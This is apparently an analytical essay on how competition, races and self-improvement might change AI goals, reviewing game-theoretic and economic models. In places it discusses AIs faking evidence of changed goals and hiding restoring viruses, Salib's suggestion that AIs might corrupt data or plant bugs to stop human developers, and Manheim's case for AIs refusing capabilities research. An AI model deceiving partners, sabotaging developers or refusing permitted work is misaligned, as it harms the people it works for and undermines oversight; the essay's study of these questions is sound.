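Miller and colleagues distinguish three environments. An AI that is far more powerful than everyone else keeps its goal because it doesn't need to please anyone. An AI with a few powerful peers will probably make some edits to its goal, and the more intelligent it is, the better it will understand which edits help. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to abandon almost its entire original goal in a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs of similar ability compete and doing slightly worse than the others is fatal.

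The paper's title refers to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any degree of intelligence. Miller and colleagues think goal editing refutes a strong version, in which every such combination is possible in every environment, but they accept a weak version, in which each combination is possible in some environment. That seems right, but the disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than the title suggests, because his thesis was about which minds are possible in principle, and his paper also listed social reasons for an agent to edit its goals.

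In their model of hyper-competition, each AI meets another at random every day and plays a game in which both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They can cooperate reliably only if each shows the other a goal that favours cooperating with partners who show the same. Let p be the fraction of an AI's goals devoted to influencing others in such ways, leaving 1 − p for everything else it wants. Anyone choosing an ally would prefer an AI that gives 51% of its concern to not betraying friends over one that gives 50%, so an AI's resources rise with p.

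Miller and colleagues don't put numbers on this, but a simple version shows why p keeps rising. Suppose that the tenth of the population with the fewest resources dies each day, that luck decides between equals, and that everyone starts at p = 0.2. An AI then has a 90% chance of surviving with 80% of its goals intact, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to it. If it alone moves to p = 0.21, it is sure to survive, and gets 0.79. So everyone moves, nobody is ahead any more, and each AI is back to a 90% chance of survival, now with 79% of its goals. In general, an AI gains by going a small amount e above the common level whenever

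1 − p − e > 0.9(1 − p),

which means whenever e is less than a tenth of 1 − p. There is always such a step while p is below one. The steps get smaller, but they never stop. By the time everyone has reached p = 0.99, each AI's prospects are worth only 0.009, and a tenth of the population still dies every day.

One of the three authors gives his game theory students a puzzle with the same structure. A villain destroys a starving city's last food, then offers to make 70% of the people able to live without eating, choosing those who have injured themselves most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or injures themselves almost to the point of death. The authors also compare the result to perfect competition in economics, where firms undercut one another until none makes a profit.

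Miller and colleagues think the surviving AIs might all end up wanting the same thing, if one utility function is best for winning resources. But the best goal near a black hole may differ from the best one in empty space, and it may also depend on what the other AIs want. Suppose that when an aggressive AI meets a passive one, the aggressive AI gets 10 and the passive one gets nothing. Two passive AIs get 5 each, and two aggressive AIs fight and lose 5 each. An AI then does better by being aggressive when most others are passive, and the reverse, so the population settles at half aggressive and half passive.

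### What happens when an assumption fails

The hyper-competition result rests on four assumptions: many AIs compete for limited resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind nearby peers is fatal, all the AIs have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. If any of these is false, p can stop well below one.

Suppose an AI receives 50 + 50p units of resources a day. If resources are plentiful enough that it can survive on 50 units, it can keep p at zero forever. It will be poorer than its rivals and may lose share to them, but nothing forces it to change its goals.

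If resources are scarce but a small lag isn't fatal, the AI has to give up some of its goals only once. Suppose it needs 60 units a day to survive, however much the others have. Then giving up 20% of its goals (p = 0.2) is enough, and it can keep the rest. The race is endless only if survival depends on an AI's rank among its rivals, as it does when the lowest tenth dies.

A technological lead also makes it easier for an AI to keep its goals. If better machinery gives it 30% more resources at every level of p, an AI with a p of about 0.54 can match rivals with a p of 1. Miller and colleagues expect such leads to disappear eventually if there is a limit to what anyone can discover, because all competitors would then learn everything useful. That could take a very long time, and an AI might lose its goals through hurried upgrades long before then.

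The most important assumption is that the AIs don't coordinate, because their sacrifice is wasteful. If they all agreed to stop at p = 0.3, the same number would die each day, but each AI's prospects would be worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is 70 times what they are worth at p = 0.99. But an AI that secretly moved to 0.31 would get 0.69, so each has a reason to cheat.

The model works only if AIs can observe one another's goals, which should also make cheats easier to catch. Miller and colleagues reply that an AI might show its changed goal to one neighbour and hide it from everyone else. They are unsure whether the AIs could avoid competing to rewrite their goals. Private deals would be difficult to police among millions of AIs scattered across space. But it is hard to believe that a dozen AIs could read one another's goals well enough to form perfect partnerships and still fail to agree on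 a limit to these changes. Agreements among several powers raise further problems, but the model doesn't show that they must fail.

### A chain of good edits

Goal editing can go badly wrong even without hyper-competition. Suppose the paperclip maker's original goal is U1, and the merged goal, U2, gives half a point for each object. A third AI, which likes thumbtacks and detests paperclips, arrives and threatens war unless the two allies adopt its goal, U3.

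Suppose war would leave the allies with 30 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks, while the three together could make 120 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By U2, war scores 30 and giving in scores 60, so both allies adopt U3. The former paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It agreed to both changes, and each was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. By U1, however, the second change took it from 30 paperclips to none, and the original war with the thumbtack maker would have been better than either outcome.

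As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues suggest that when the AI changes its goal from U1 to U2, it also make itself strongly averse to any later change that would be worse by U1. If it later moves to U3, that goal must include the same aversion to changes that would be worse by U2. The AI then changes its goal only if the change looks good by every goal it has ever had. In the example, it would refuse to join the third AI.

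An ally has reason to dislike this safeguard. It has made a deal with an AI that has goal U2, but U1 still determines which changes the AI may make to itself. The AI could therefore return to pursuing paperclips alone, because that would be an improvement by U1. Miller and colleagues note that the AI may also want to limit its future self's power to add new restrictions, in case that self shuts out the old goal altogether. But a thumbtack maker won't put much trust in an ally that could drop its thumbtack goal at the next edit, so the more the AI protects its old goal, the less credible its new goal is as a promise.

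The safeguard would not stop p from rising, either. An AI at risk of death makes more paperclips by surviving with 1% of its old goal than by dying with all of it, so every step would be acceptable under U1. The safeguard would block only edits that turned the AI against paperclips. If survival required such an edit, AIs without the safeguard would replace those that had it.

The choice of merged goal may offer better protection. If U2 had counted only the smaller of the two piles, war would have scored 30 and giving in would have scored zero, because it would have left no paperclips. The allies would have refused to give in, even without a veto from U1. A goal that protects both partners from each other can also protect them from a third party, as long as war would leave them with something.

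### Credibility without editing

Editing a goal is only one way to assure the thumbtack maker that it is safe from attack. Another is a contract, which companies use. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares two AIs to two corporations that can either trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcement and miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble with managers who pursue their own interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could build a third AI with a compromise goal and hand their resources to it, leaving no managers with other aims. This would be succession, since the original AIs need not edit themselves, but the effect on the goals is the same.

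Contracts work well when somebody can enforce them. The two AIs in the example are the strongest powers around, so nobody can.

Reputation might also keep an AI honest, since one that breaks its word may find no partners later. But an AI that gains 95% of everything by one betrayal may not need partners. Miller and colleagues add that the ability to edit goals makes reputation less useful. An AI could break a promise and then win back trust by visibly making itself honest, so it has less to lose by cheating. Once everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious. They compare this to a first date on which a person could cast a spell forcing themselves to tell the truth, and would seem to be hiding something if they declined.

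Readable programs are a more serious alternative. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The simplest peaceful program, CliqueBot, attacks unless the other program is identical to it. If both AIs submit CliqueBot, each gets 50 units. An AI that switches to a different program provokes an attack and gets at most 40, so neither gains by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described this kind of equilibrium, called a program equilibrium, in 2004.

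CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it would attack over a difference as small as an added comment, which doesn't change how a program runs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this by looking for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will keep the peace with it. It keeps the peace if it finds one and attacks if it doesn't, so nobody can exploit it.

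Two DupocBots keep the peace if the limit on proof length is generous enough, even though each waits for proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that both programs keep the peace. If S had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and keep the peace, so S would be true. The programs' logic can therefore establish that if S has a proof, S is true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, both programs find it, and neither attacks. Duclaux and colleagues have checked such results by computer.

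Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If that probability is 5%, the nested simulations end after about 20 steps on average. With three players, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simple version never finishes.

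None of these players has changed its goal. The paperclip maker gets its 50 units and still wants only paperclips. This is a strong objection to the idea that competition forces AIs to edit their goals to win trust, because the p model assumes that showing the right goal is the only reliable way to cooperate.

The objection has limits. A readable program is no help if its owner can replace it after the inspection, though the same is true of a readable goal. Programs may also be hard to read. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be transparent to each other in a way humans can't, but real AIs might show one another only part of their code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities about which opponent it faced. In their experiments with a game like the one between the two AIs, more transparency increased both the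 cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the cooperation that simulated selection favoured.

### Who can see what an agent wants

Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1992, when Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed letting selection act on preferences. In their approach, agents pursue whatever they want, but how well they reproduce depends on material payoffs, such as food or money. An agent with unusual preferences may do better than one that cares only about its payoff if those preferences change how others behave.

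DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a standard example. Two agents each choose how much effort to make. An agent that makes effort a, with a partner who makes effort b, receives

a(kb + m − a),

where m is a fixed number and k measures how much the partner's effort helps, or hurts if k is negative. Each agent tries to maximise its own payoff plus α times its partner's. It is selfish if α is zero, altruistic if α is positive, and spiteful if α is negative. The economist Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that, when agents know each other's preferences, selection settles at α = k/(2 − k).

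With k = 1/2 and m = 6, two selfish agents who meet each make an effort of 4 and receive 16. When a rare altruist with α = 1/3 meets a selfish agent, the altruist works harder. This makes effort more rewarding for its partner, so the partner works harder too, and the altruist receives about 16.07. The selfish partner receives even more, but altruism still spreads because most selfish agents meet each other and receive only 16. Once every agent is an altruist with α = 1/3, each receives about 16.9.

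Becoming altruistic benefits an agent only if its partner can see the change. If the altruist's preferences are hidden, the selfish partner has no reason to change its effort and stays at 4. The altruist still works harder than is good for it and gets about 15.89, less than it would have got by being selfish.

Visibility can also produce spite. If k is −1, so that each agent's effort harms the other, selection settles at α = −1/3, which makes everyone spiteful, and each agent's payoff falls from 4 to about 3.4. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* raises the same concern about AIs, for which spite could be a useful way to commit to a threat. More generally, *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) found that in almost every game, an agent can benefit from some departure from caring only about its own payoff, because it changes how other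 players behave.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when agents can have any preferences, the outcomes selection can sustain depend on whether agents can observe each other's preferences. If nobody can, selection can sustain only outcomes that would also be equilibria among agents who care only about their own payoffs. Wasteful outcomes are unstable if everyone can observe everyone else's preferences. For example, in a population that always fights, a few newcomers could fight everyone else but recognise and cooperate with one another. They would lose nothing against the old population and gain whenever they met each other, so they would spread.

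Efficiency in these models means high material payoffs, so agents could share resources very efficiently even after all of them had lost their original goals. The result makes a merger between rivals more plausible, but it doesn't show that either rival's goals would survive many rounds of selection.

The quality of the evidence about preferences also matters. In the 2007 model, even a rare chance to see an opponent's preferences perfectly can destabilize an otherwise stable equilibrium. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal leaves every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who switches does worse) stable, however often agents receive the signal. For AIs, one conclusive inspection might therefore matter more than years of vague hints.

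An AI would have strong reasons to fake evidence that it has changed its goal, since it serves its old goal best by convincing others that it has changed when it hasn't. Miller and colleagues also imagine an AI that really edits its goal but hides a virus that will restore the old one later. The edited AI doesn't want to change back, so it has to spend resources searching for a virus its earlier self may have left. Its allies worry about the same virus. The search and the allies' worry both make editing less worthwhile. However, an AI may be unable to keep its goals private, because its actions will reveal some of them.

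DiGiovanni and colleagues question the assumption, behind much of this work, that agents always respond rationally to what they see. If agents can instead commit to a fixed action, as some readable programs do, altruistic or spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable outcome. The result changes again if complicated strategies take more resources to learn and run. In a single game, a fixed action takes the fewest resources, and selection favours the one that selfish agents would choose. Across many different games, a separate rule for each takes far more. When complexity required enough extra resources in their simulations, selection favoured agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences, because they could use one set of preferences to choose their actions in every game.

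The same may apply to the paperclip maker. If it needs to reassure one rival about one kind of attack, it could keep its goal and bind itself to a rule that the rival can read. But if the thumbtack maker worries about forms of betrayal that neither can list in advance, a rule won't cover them all, and a real change in the paperclip maker's goal would be more reassuring.

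## AIs that race to improve themselves

An AI might change its goal deliberately to win allies, but an AI rushing to improve itself might change its goal by accident. *Self-improvement races*, a 2016 post by Caspar Oesterheld on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, describes how rivalry could cause such accidents. AIs gain power by rewriting their own programs or building better successors, but any upgrade might also alter their goals. Oesterheld compares this to a charity that hires a director who has done well elsewhere. The charity may gain influence, but it may also become something its founders would have disliked.

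An AI can more easily find an upgrade that will probably preserve its goal than one that certainly will. If it accepts some risk that its goal will change, it has more upgrades to choose from and can improve faster. If two AIs are racing for control and the loser gets nothing, each has a reason to skip some of the checks on its upgrades, and both may take risks that neither would have taken alone.

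### Why checking takes time

Oesterheld gives some theoretical reasons why checking is hard. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it pursues a given goal. Löb's theorem, which helps two DupocBots cooperate, is an obstacle here because, roughly, it prevents a logical system from proving that another system of the same strength is reliable. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has also argued that the only way to find out what most complex systems will do is to run them.

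Safe upgrades are still possible. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking all programs, but an AI could restrict itself to programs that it can check. This would slow it down compared with a rival that merely tests its upgrades and keeps the ones that seem to work.

Small risks also accumulate, as Yudkowsky pointed out. With a 0.1% chance of losing its goal at each upgrade, an AI has about a 37% chance of keeping it through 1,000 upgrades. If a race made the AI check its upgrades less and the risk rose to 1%, that chance would fall to about 1 in 23,000.

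This calculation treats the risk from each upgrade as separate, but bad decisions can also compound. Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfectly rational agent with the right kind of foresight can safely have the power to modify itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent is slightly less than perfectly rational.

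Suppose an AI can earn up to one point at each step and values a point at the next step at 0.99 of a point now, so its whole future is worth at most 100 points. It always picks an option within 0.01 points of the best. Damage hundreds of steps ahead counts for very little now, so the AI might accept a modification that causes it. Measured at step t, the loss in future value can be as large as 0.01/0.99^(t−1), which is about 1.5 points at step 500 and all 100 points by about step 920.

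An AI that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong idea of its goal does much better. If its score for each step is off by at most 0.01, it loses at most 2 points out of 100, however long it runs, because it never accepts a modification that looks worse when judged by its almost correct goal. Both results are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody steps in to correct the AI. Haste could make an AI both worse informed and worse at choosing, but in their model only bad choices do more damage over time.

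### When haste pays

How much risk a rival can push an AI to accept depends on how much speed the AI gains by upgrading hastily. In an illustrative game, two AIs race for control of the world, and each can upgrade carefully or hastily. If both choose the same approach, each wins half the time. A hasty AI beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful AI keeps its goal with probability 0.99 and a hasty one with probability k. Each AI values an outcome only if it wins with its own goal intact.

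If both AIs are careful, each has a 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 chance of getting what it wants. If one switches to haste, its chance becomes 0.8k, which is higher if k is above about 0.62. If the rival is already hasty, an AI has a 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 chance if it stays careful and a 0.5k chance if it is hasty too, so haste is better if k is above about 0.40.

Suppose k is 0.7. Haste is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both AIs are hasty and each gets 0.35 instead of 0.495. There is a 30% chance that the winner has lost its original goal, in which case a successor that neither AI wanted controls the world. Without a rival, either AI would have been careful, because that would give it 0.99 instead of 0.7.

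If k is 0.5, two careful AIs have no reason to change, because an AI that switched to haste would get only 0.4. Two hasty AIs get 0.25 each and also have no reason to change, because an AI that became careful alone would get 0.198. Each AI's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. At k = 0.5, an AI should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 35% chance that its rival will be. At k = 0.6, it needs to be about 87% sure.

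When k is below 0.40, each AI does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Making hasty upgrades safer can therefore make the winner more likely to lose its goal. If better testing raised k from 0.3 to 0.7, both AIs would switch from care to haste, and the chance of that loss would rise from 1% to 30%.

An AI would accept a surprisingly large risk of losing its goal. In a race of 100 upgrades, a careful AI has about a 0.01% chance of losing its goal at each one. Rushing is the better choice against any rival as long as the risk per upgrade is below about 0.48%, nearly fifty times the careful AI's risk.

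The result also depends on how much the AIs dislike each other's goals. If a rival winning with its goal intact is worth half as much as winning oneself, haste is always better only if k is above about 0.80, and care is always better if k is below about 0.57. Oesterheld expects AIs to race harder than countries for this reason. Most humans want fairly similar things, and may prefer an enemy's victory to an uncontrolled AI. An AI with human values has less to lose from a risky upgrade if its rival's values are very strange. But Oesterheld notes that AIs may be better than humans at communicating and negotiating compromises.

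Rivals may also be unequal. Suppose an AI is behind and would win 10% of the time if it were careful, but 40% if it were hasty. It does better with haste whenever k is above about 0.25. An AI that would win 90% of the time with care has little to gain from haste. Even if haste guaranteed victory, it would be the better choice only if k were above 0.89. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency to take risks when behind, in a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A leader's caution may therefore not be enough, because the AI behind it has the strongest reason to gamble.

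### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar race between teams of people to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. In the game above, e was 1.

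When μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners, so teams take fewer risks. Less enmity also makes the race safer. The number of teams and what they know about one another have less obvious effects. The table shows the chance of disaster for teams with e = 1, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

| Maximum ability (μ) | Teams | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
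|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore recommends that teams merge in most situations. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts spending towards speed.

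The race is safest when no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If all abilities are public, the most able team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while a team that leads by more than 1 can be completely safe. Making all abilities public can still be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second.

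The result about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck play a part, so a higher score only improves a competitor's chances. States that learn their rivals' abilities may find a wide gap and take fewer risks, or find a narrow one and cut corners on safety. They find that the first effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory, so public information is usually safer than private. They mention that Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

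This seems more realistic for research, where the most capable team doesn't always finish first. It may be less realistic for AIs that improve by known methods, since the one with more computers might win almost every time.

Knowing what a rival is doing may matter more than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Further progress raises profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of disaster. The firm would like to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

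Both firms may race until disaster strikes if news travels slowly, or if each suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. With moderate trust, somewhat faster news can therefore break an agreement to stop early, while much faster news can restore it.

AIs that can read each other's programs might be in a good position to make such an agreement. But in this model, a disaster hurts both firms equally and ends the race. An AI that loses its goal in an upgrade, however, may still be able to win, and its rival can't rely on it to stop.

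### Whether AIs would want to improve at all

Oesterheld assumes that AIs would want to improve themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to do so would have good reason not to. People worry about building AIs more capable than themselves because nobody knows how to make sure that such AIs share their makers' goals (the alignment problem). Salib thinks an AI that builds a more capable AI has the same problem.

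Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a smarter AI to collect steel. The new AI might start by taking apart the computers its maker runs on. Giving the new AI its maker's goal may not help, because two AIs with a goal such as "make as many paperclips as I can" would compete with each other.

Even if the two AIs instead shared a single score that counted every paperclip either of them made, training on that score would not guarantee that they came to want a high score. In Salib's example, training rewards the first AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal. Its successor trains on the same score, discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI never wanted paperclips for their own sake, and now it has a powerful rival for metal. The first AI can't easily pass on its goal of bending metal,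 because that goal is spread across billions of numerical settings that nobody knows how to interpret.

Salib distinguishes three abilities: seeing the danger of a more capable AI, building one, and making sure it has the right goals. He thinks AIs will probably acquire them in that order. Most people can understand the danger, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. So he predicts that progress would level off for a time at about human ability, as AIs refused to go further until they had solved alignment. People could still keep improving AIs, so continued progress would not show that AIs want to improve themselves.

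The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which models a world where the stronger always take what they want from the weaker. A paperclip-making AI could become powerful only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. But that AI would keep everything, leaving no metal for paperclips, so the first AI never switches it on. It would still switch on AIs that do research, because they couldn't take its resources. Gans notes that the argument fails if an AI can gain power without becoming or creating a separate agent, or if it can reliably specify the goals of the AIs it creates.

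Gans's model contains only one AI. With rivals, refusing to build a dangerous successor protects the paperclips only if nobody else builds one.

### Refusing when a rival might not

Salib accepts that an arms race could push AIs into improving themselves even if none of them wants to. He gives two reasons for hope. AIs might show each other their code, or infer what exact copies of themselves will do, and so cooperate better than people can. Very few AIs might also be able to improve themselves, and the first would have no rival. In a footnote, he adds that AI development may be less like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, and more like a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other does. The Institute for Law & AI republished the paper in 2026 with the 2024 discussion of competition unchanged.

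In terms of the careful-or-hasty game, Salib claims that k is low. If k were below 0.40, the AIs would need no agreement, because being careful would always be the better choice. But this assumes that the AIs have a careful way to upgrade, and Salib argues that they would not have one until they solved alignment. Until then, their only safe choice would be not to upgrade.

Suppose an AI that doesn't upgrade always keeps its goal but has only a 2% chance of beating a rival that does, and an AI that upgrades has a probability k of keeping its goal. If neither upgrades, each has a 0.5 chance of winning with its goal intact, while an AI that upgrades alone has a 0.98k chance. Not upgrading is therefore better if the rival doesn't upgrade either and k is below about 0.51. But if the rival upgrades, an AI has a 0.02 chance if it doesn't upgrade and a 0.5k chance if it does, so upgrading is better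 even if k is only 0.05. Salib seems right that this could be a stag hunt. His argument is strong for an AI without rivals, but with rivals it depends almost entirely on whether the AIs trust each other not to upgrade.

The more AIs there are, the harder it is for them to trust each other not to upgrade. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 95% chance of refusing to upgrade, the chance that all of them refuse is only 36%. The AI that upgrades will probably be the one that worries least about its goals, or most overestimates its ability to preserve them. Salib suggests that a few AIs might stop people from building more AIs by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. That would keep the number of rivals small, but the AIs would have to defeat human developers without first improving themselves.

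In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim applies a similar argument to AIs that work for AI companies. He argues that they are building their own replacements, which may not share their goals. One commenter describes a tabletop exercise in which people played AIs whose goals differed from those of humans. The AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the result. Another commenter objects that an AI might expect some other company's AI to go ahead anyway, and would be under pressure to believe that its own alignment methods work. A third replies that people race partly because they are unsure the danger is real, and that more capable AIs would be less unsure. That might make them want to stop, but an AI that is sure of the danger could still be unsure what its rivals will do.

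### Upgrades that leave the goal alone

Another objection is that an AI could become much more powerful without changing its goals. It could buy faster computers, add memory, make exact copies of itself, or train narrow programs to use as tools.

Salib replies that exact copies may compete if each wants to make paperclips itself. He thinks such self-centred goals are likely, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. He adds that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. He concedes that faster hardware is safer, but an AI that had to build its own chip factory would be easy to notice. A mind that ran thousands of times faster might also develop different priorities.

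These are real risks, but they seem much smaller than the risk of training a new mind. An AI could delete its copies after each task, as Shulman's superorganisms do, before they develop aims of their own. This objection weakens Salib's prediction of a pause at human ability. The race is also less dangerous if AIs can compete by buying computers, because they have less need to risk their goals. But if all of them use the safe upgrades, none gains an advantage, and they may have to take a risky one to get ahead.

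Finally, an AI might solve the alignment problem for itself. Salib agrees that it could then improve itself without fear. But he thinks AIs will probably not solve the problem before they can improve themselves, and that if it were that easy, people would have solved it too. However, an AI only slightly more capable than people might find a solution they had missed. Its solution also needs to preserve only its own goal, which may be easier if that goal is simple. An AI that wants a precisely defined kind of paperclip might check its successors quickly, while one that cares about everything people care about is still working out what to check. The race would then favour simple goals, even if complicated ones are no harder to pursue.

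In the careful-or-hasty game, an AI that had solved the problem could upgrade hastily and still have a k of 0.99. If both AIs had solved it, both would be hasty and each would get 0.495, just as if both had been careful. The winner would almost certainly keep its goal, but the loser would still get nothing.

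## Investors with different aims in one market

In a race for control of the world, the loser may get nothing, but in a market, an agent that owns a tenth of the world's wealth this year can invest it and still own something next year. So one possible reply to Hanson's and Bostrom's forecasts is that an agent that loves books can save, invest and, if it must, fight exactly as its most ruthless rival does, and spend its gains on books later. If it copies the rival perfectly, it should do just as well without changing its goal.

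### Copying a ruthless rival

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He starts from a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. Investors who care mostly about the future reinvest everything and keep their share of a growing world. Those who prefer to spend now lose share, until extremely patient investors control nearly everything. After that, shares hardly change, and someone who owns 1% of the world might keep that share for a very long time.

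The past thousand years have been very different from this. Christiano's explanation is that people have been the most important resource, and nobody can control what the next generation will want. Parents influence their children's values only weakly. An owner of 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income goes to workers as wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners also die and leave their money to managers who don't quite share their aims. If each generation of managers diverted 10% of the money still serving the founder's purpose, only about 35% of the original endowment would serve that purpose after ten generations.

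Machine intelligence might remove all of these obstacles. If machines do the work, someone who owns 1% of the machines also collects 1% of the income from labour. Owners could build machines that share their values, including managers that never die. If machines won equal political representation, and 1% of them shared an owner's values, there would be no particular reason to expect politics to work against those values. Christiano called all this plausible but far from certain. He also worried that machines with alien values might gain a large share of the world during the transition and then keep it.

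In 2019 he named the underlying idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose an AI with bad goals has some strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future. According to the assumption, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain about as much influence, in a form they can later use for any purpose, such as money or computers. The name comes from mathematics. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then steal that strategy.

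The assumption is better treated as something to aim for than as a fact. To copy a very capable AI, people would need the help of AIs that were just as capable and served them faithfully. Even then, the argument holds only to the extent that the game is symmetrical, meaning that the book-lover can make every move the arsonist can.

### Which investors survive

The economic theory of who survives in a market began with arguments about firms, according to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007). Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that the economic system selects firms that make profits, regardless of their reasoning and motives. If that is right, a market selects for behaviour, and an agent can behave competitively in pursuit of almost any goal.

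Lawrence Blume and David Easley first tested the idea on investors in 1992. Sandroni (2000) summarises their result in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* If all investors follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next returns eventually own everything. If nobody invests this way, the richest investors may not be the best predictors.

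The logarithm matters because gains and losses multiply. Suppose one investment grows by a safe 5% a year, while another multiplies the money invested by either 1.6 or 0.5 each year, with equal probability. Both return 5% a year on average. But a good year and a bad year in the second turn 100 into 80, so someone who always puts all their money into it will almost certainly lose nearly all of it eventually. An agent that wants the highest expected number of books is indifferent between the two investments. In the 1992 model, an agent's goal can therefore ruin it by making it too willing to take risks.

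This changes when investors choose how much to save and can trade every kind of risk. Alvaro Sandroni showed that under these conditions, if some of a group of equally patient investors predict accurately, they are the ones who survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies. They found that an investor's survival depends only on beliefs and the discount factor, which is the weight the investor gives to satisfaction one period from now compared with satisfaction today.

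Their later survey, Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combines the two in a survival index. If events are independent and their probabilities don't change, investor i has the index

log βᵢ − Σ pₛ log(pₛ / qᵢₛ).

Here βᵢ is the investor's discount factor, pₛ is the true probability of event s, and qᵢₛ is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum over all events, called relative entropy, measures the error in the investor's beliefs and is zero only if they are exactly right. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

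The result requires complete markets, in which investors can buy, for each possible event, a security that pays only if that event happens. It also requires bounded total wealth, meaning that the goods available in each period stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. Under these conditions, investors with wrong beliefs ruin themselves by trading, because they sell securities that will pay off to buy more of the ones they wrongly expect to pay off.

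Suppose two investors differ in patience but have the same accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and consumes 1% of her wealth each period. The other has a discount factor of 0.98 and consumes 2%. The ratio of the less patient investor's consumption to the other's is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 each period, so it falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 periods and about 0.6% after 500.

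Mistaken beliefs can lower an investor's index as much as impatience does. Believing that a fair coin lands heads 57% of the time lowers it by about 0.01, as does having a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99. If the patient investor thought the chance of heads was 60%, and the less patient one knew it was 50%, the patient investor would vanish instead.

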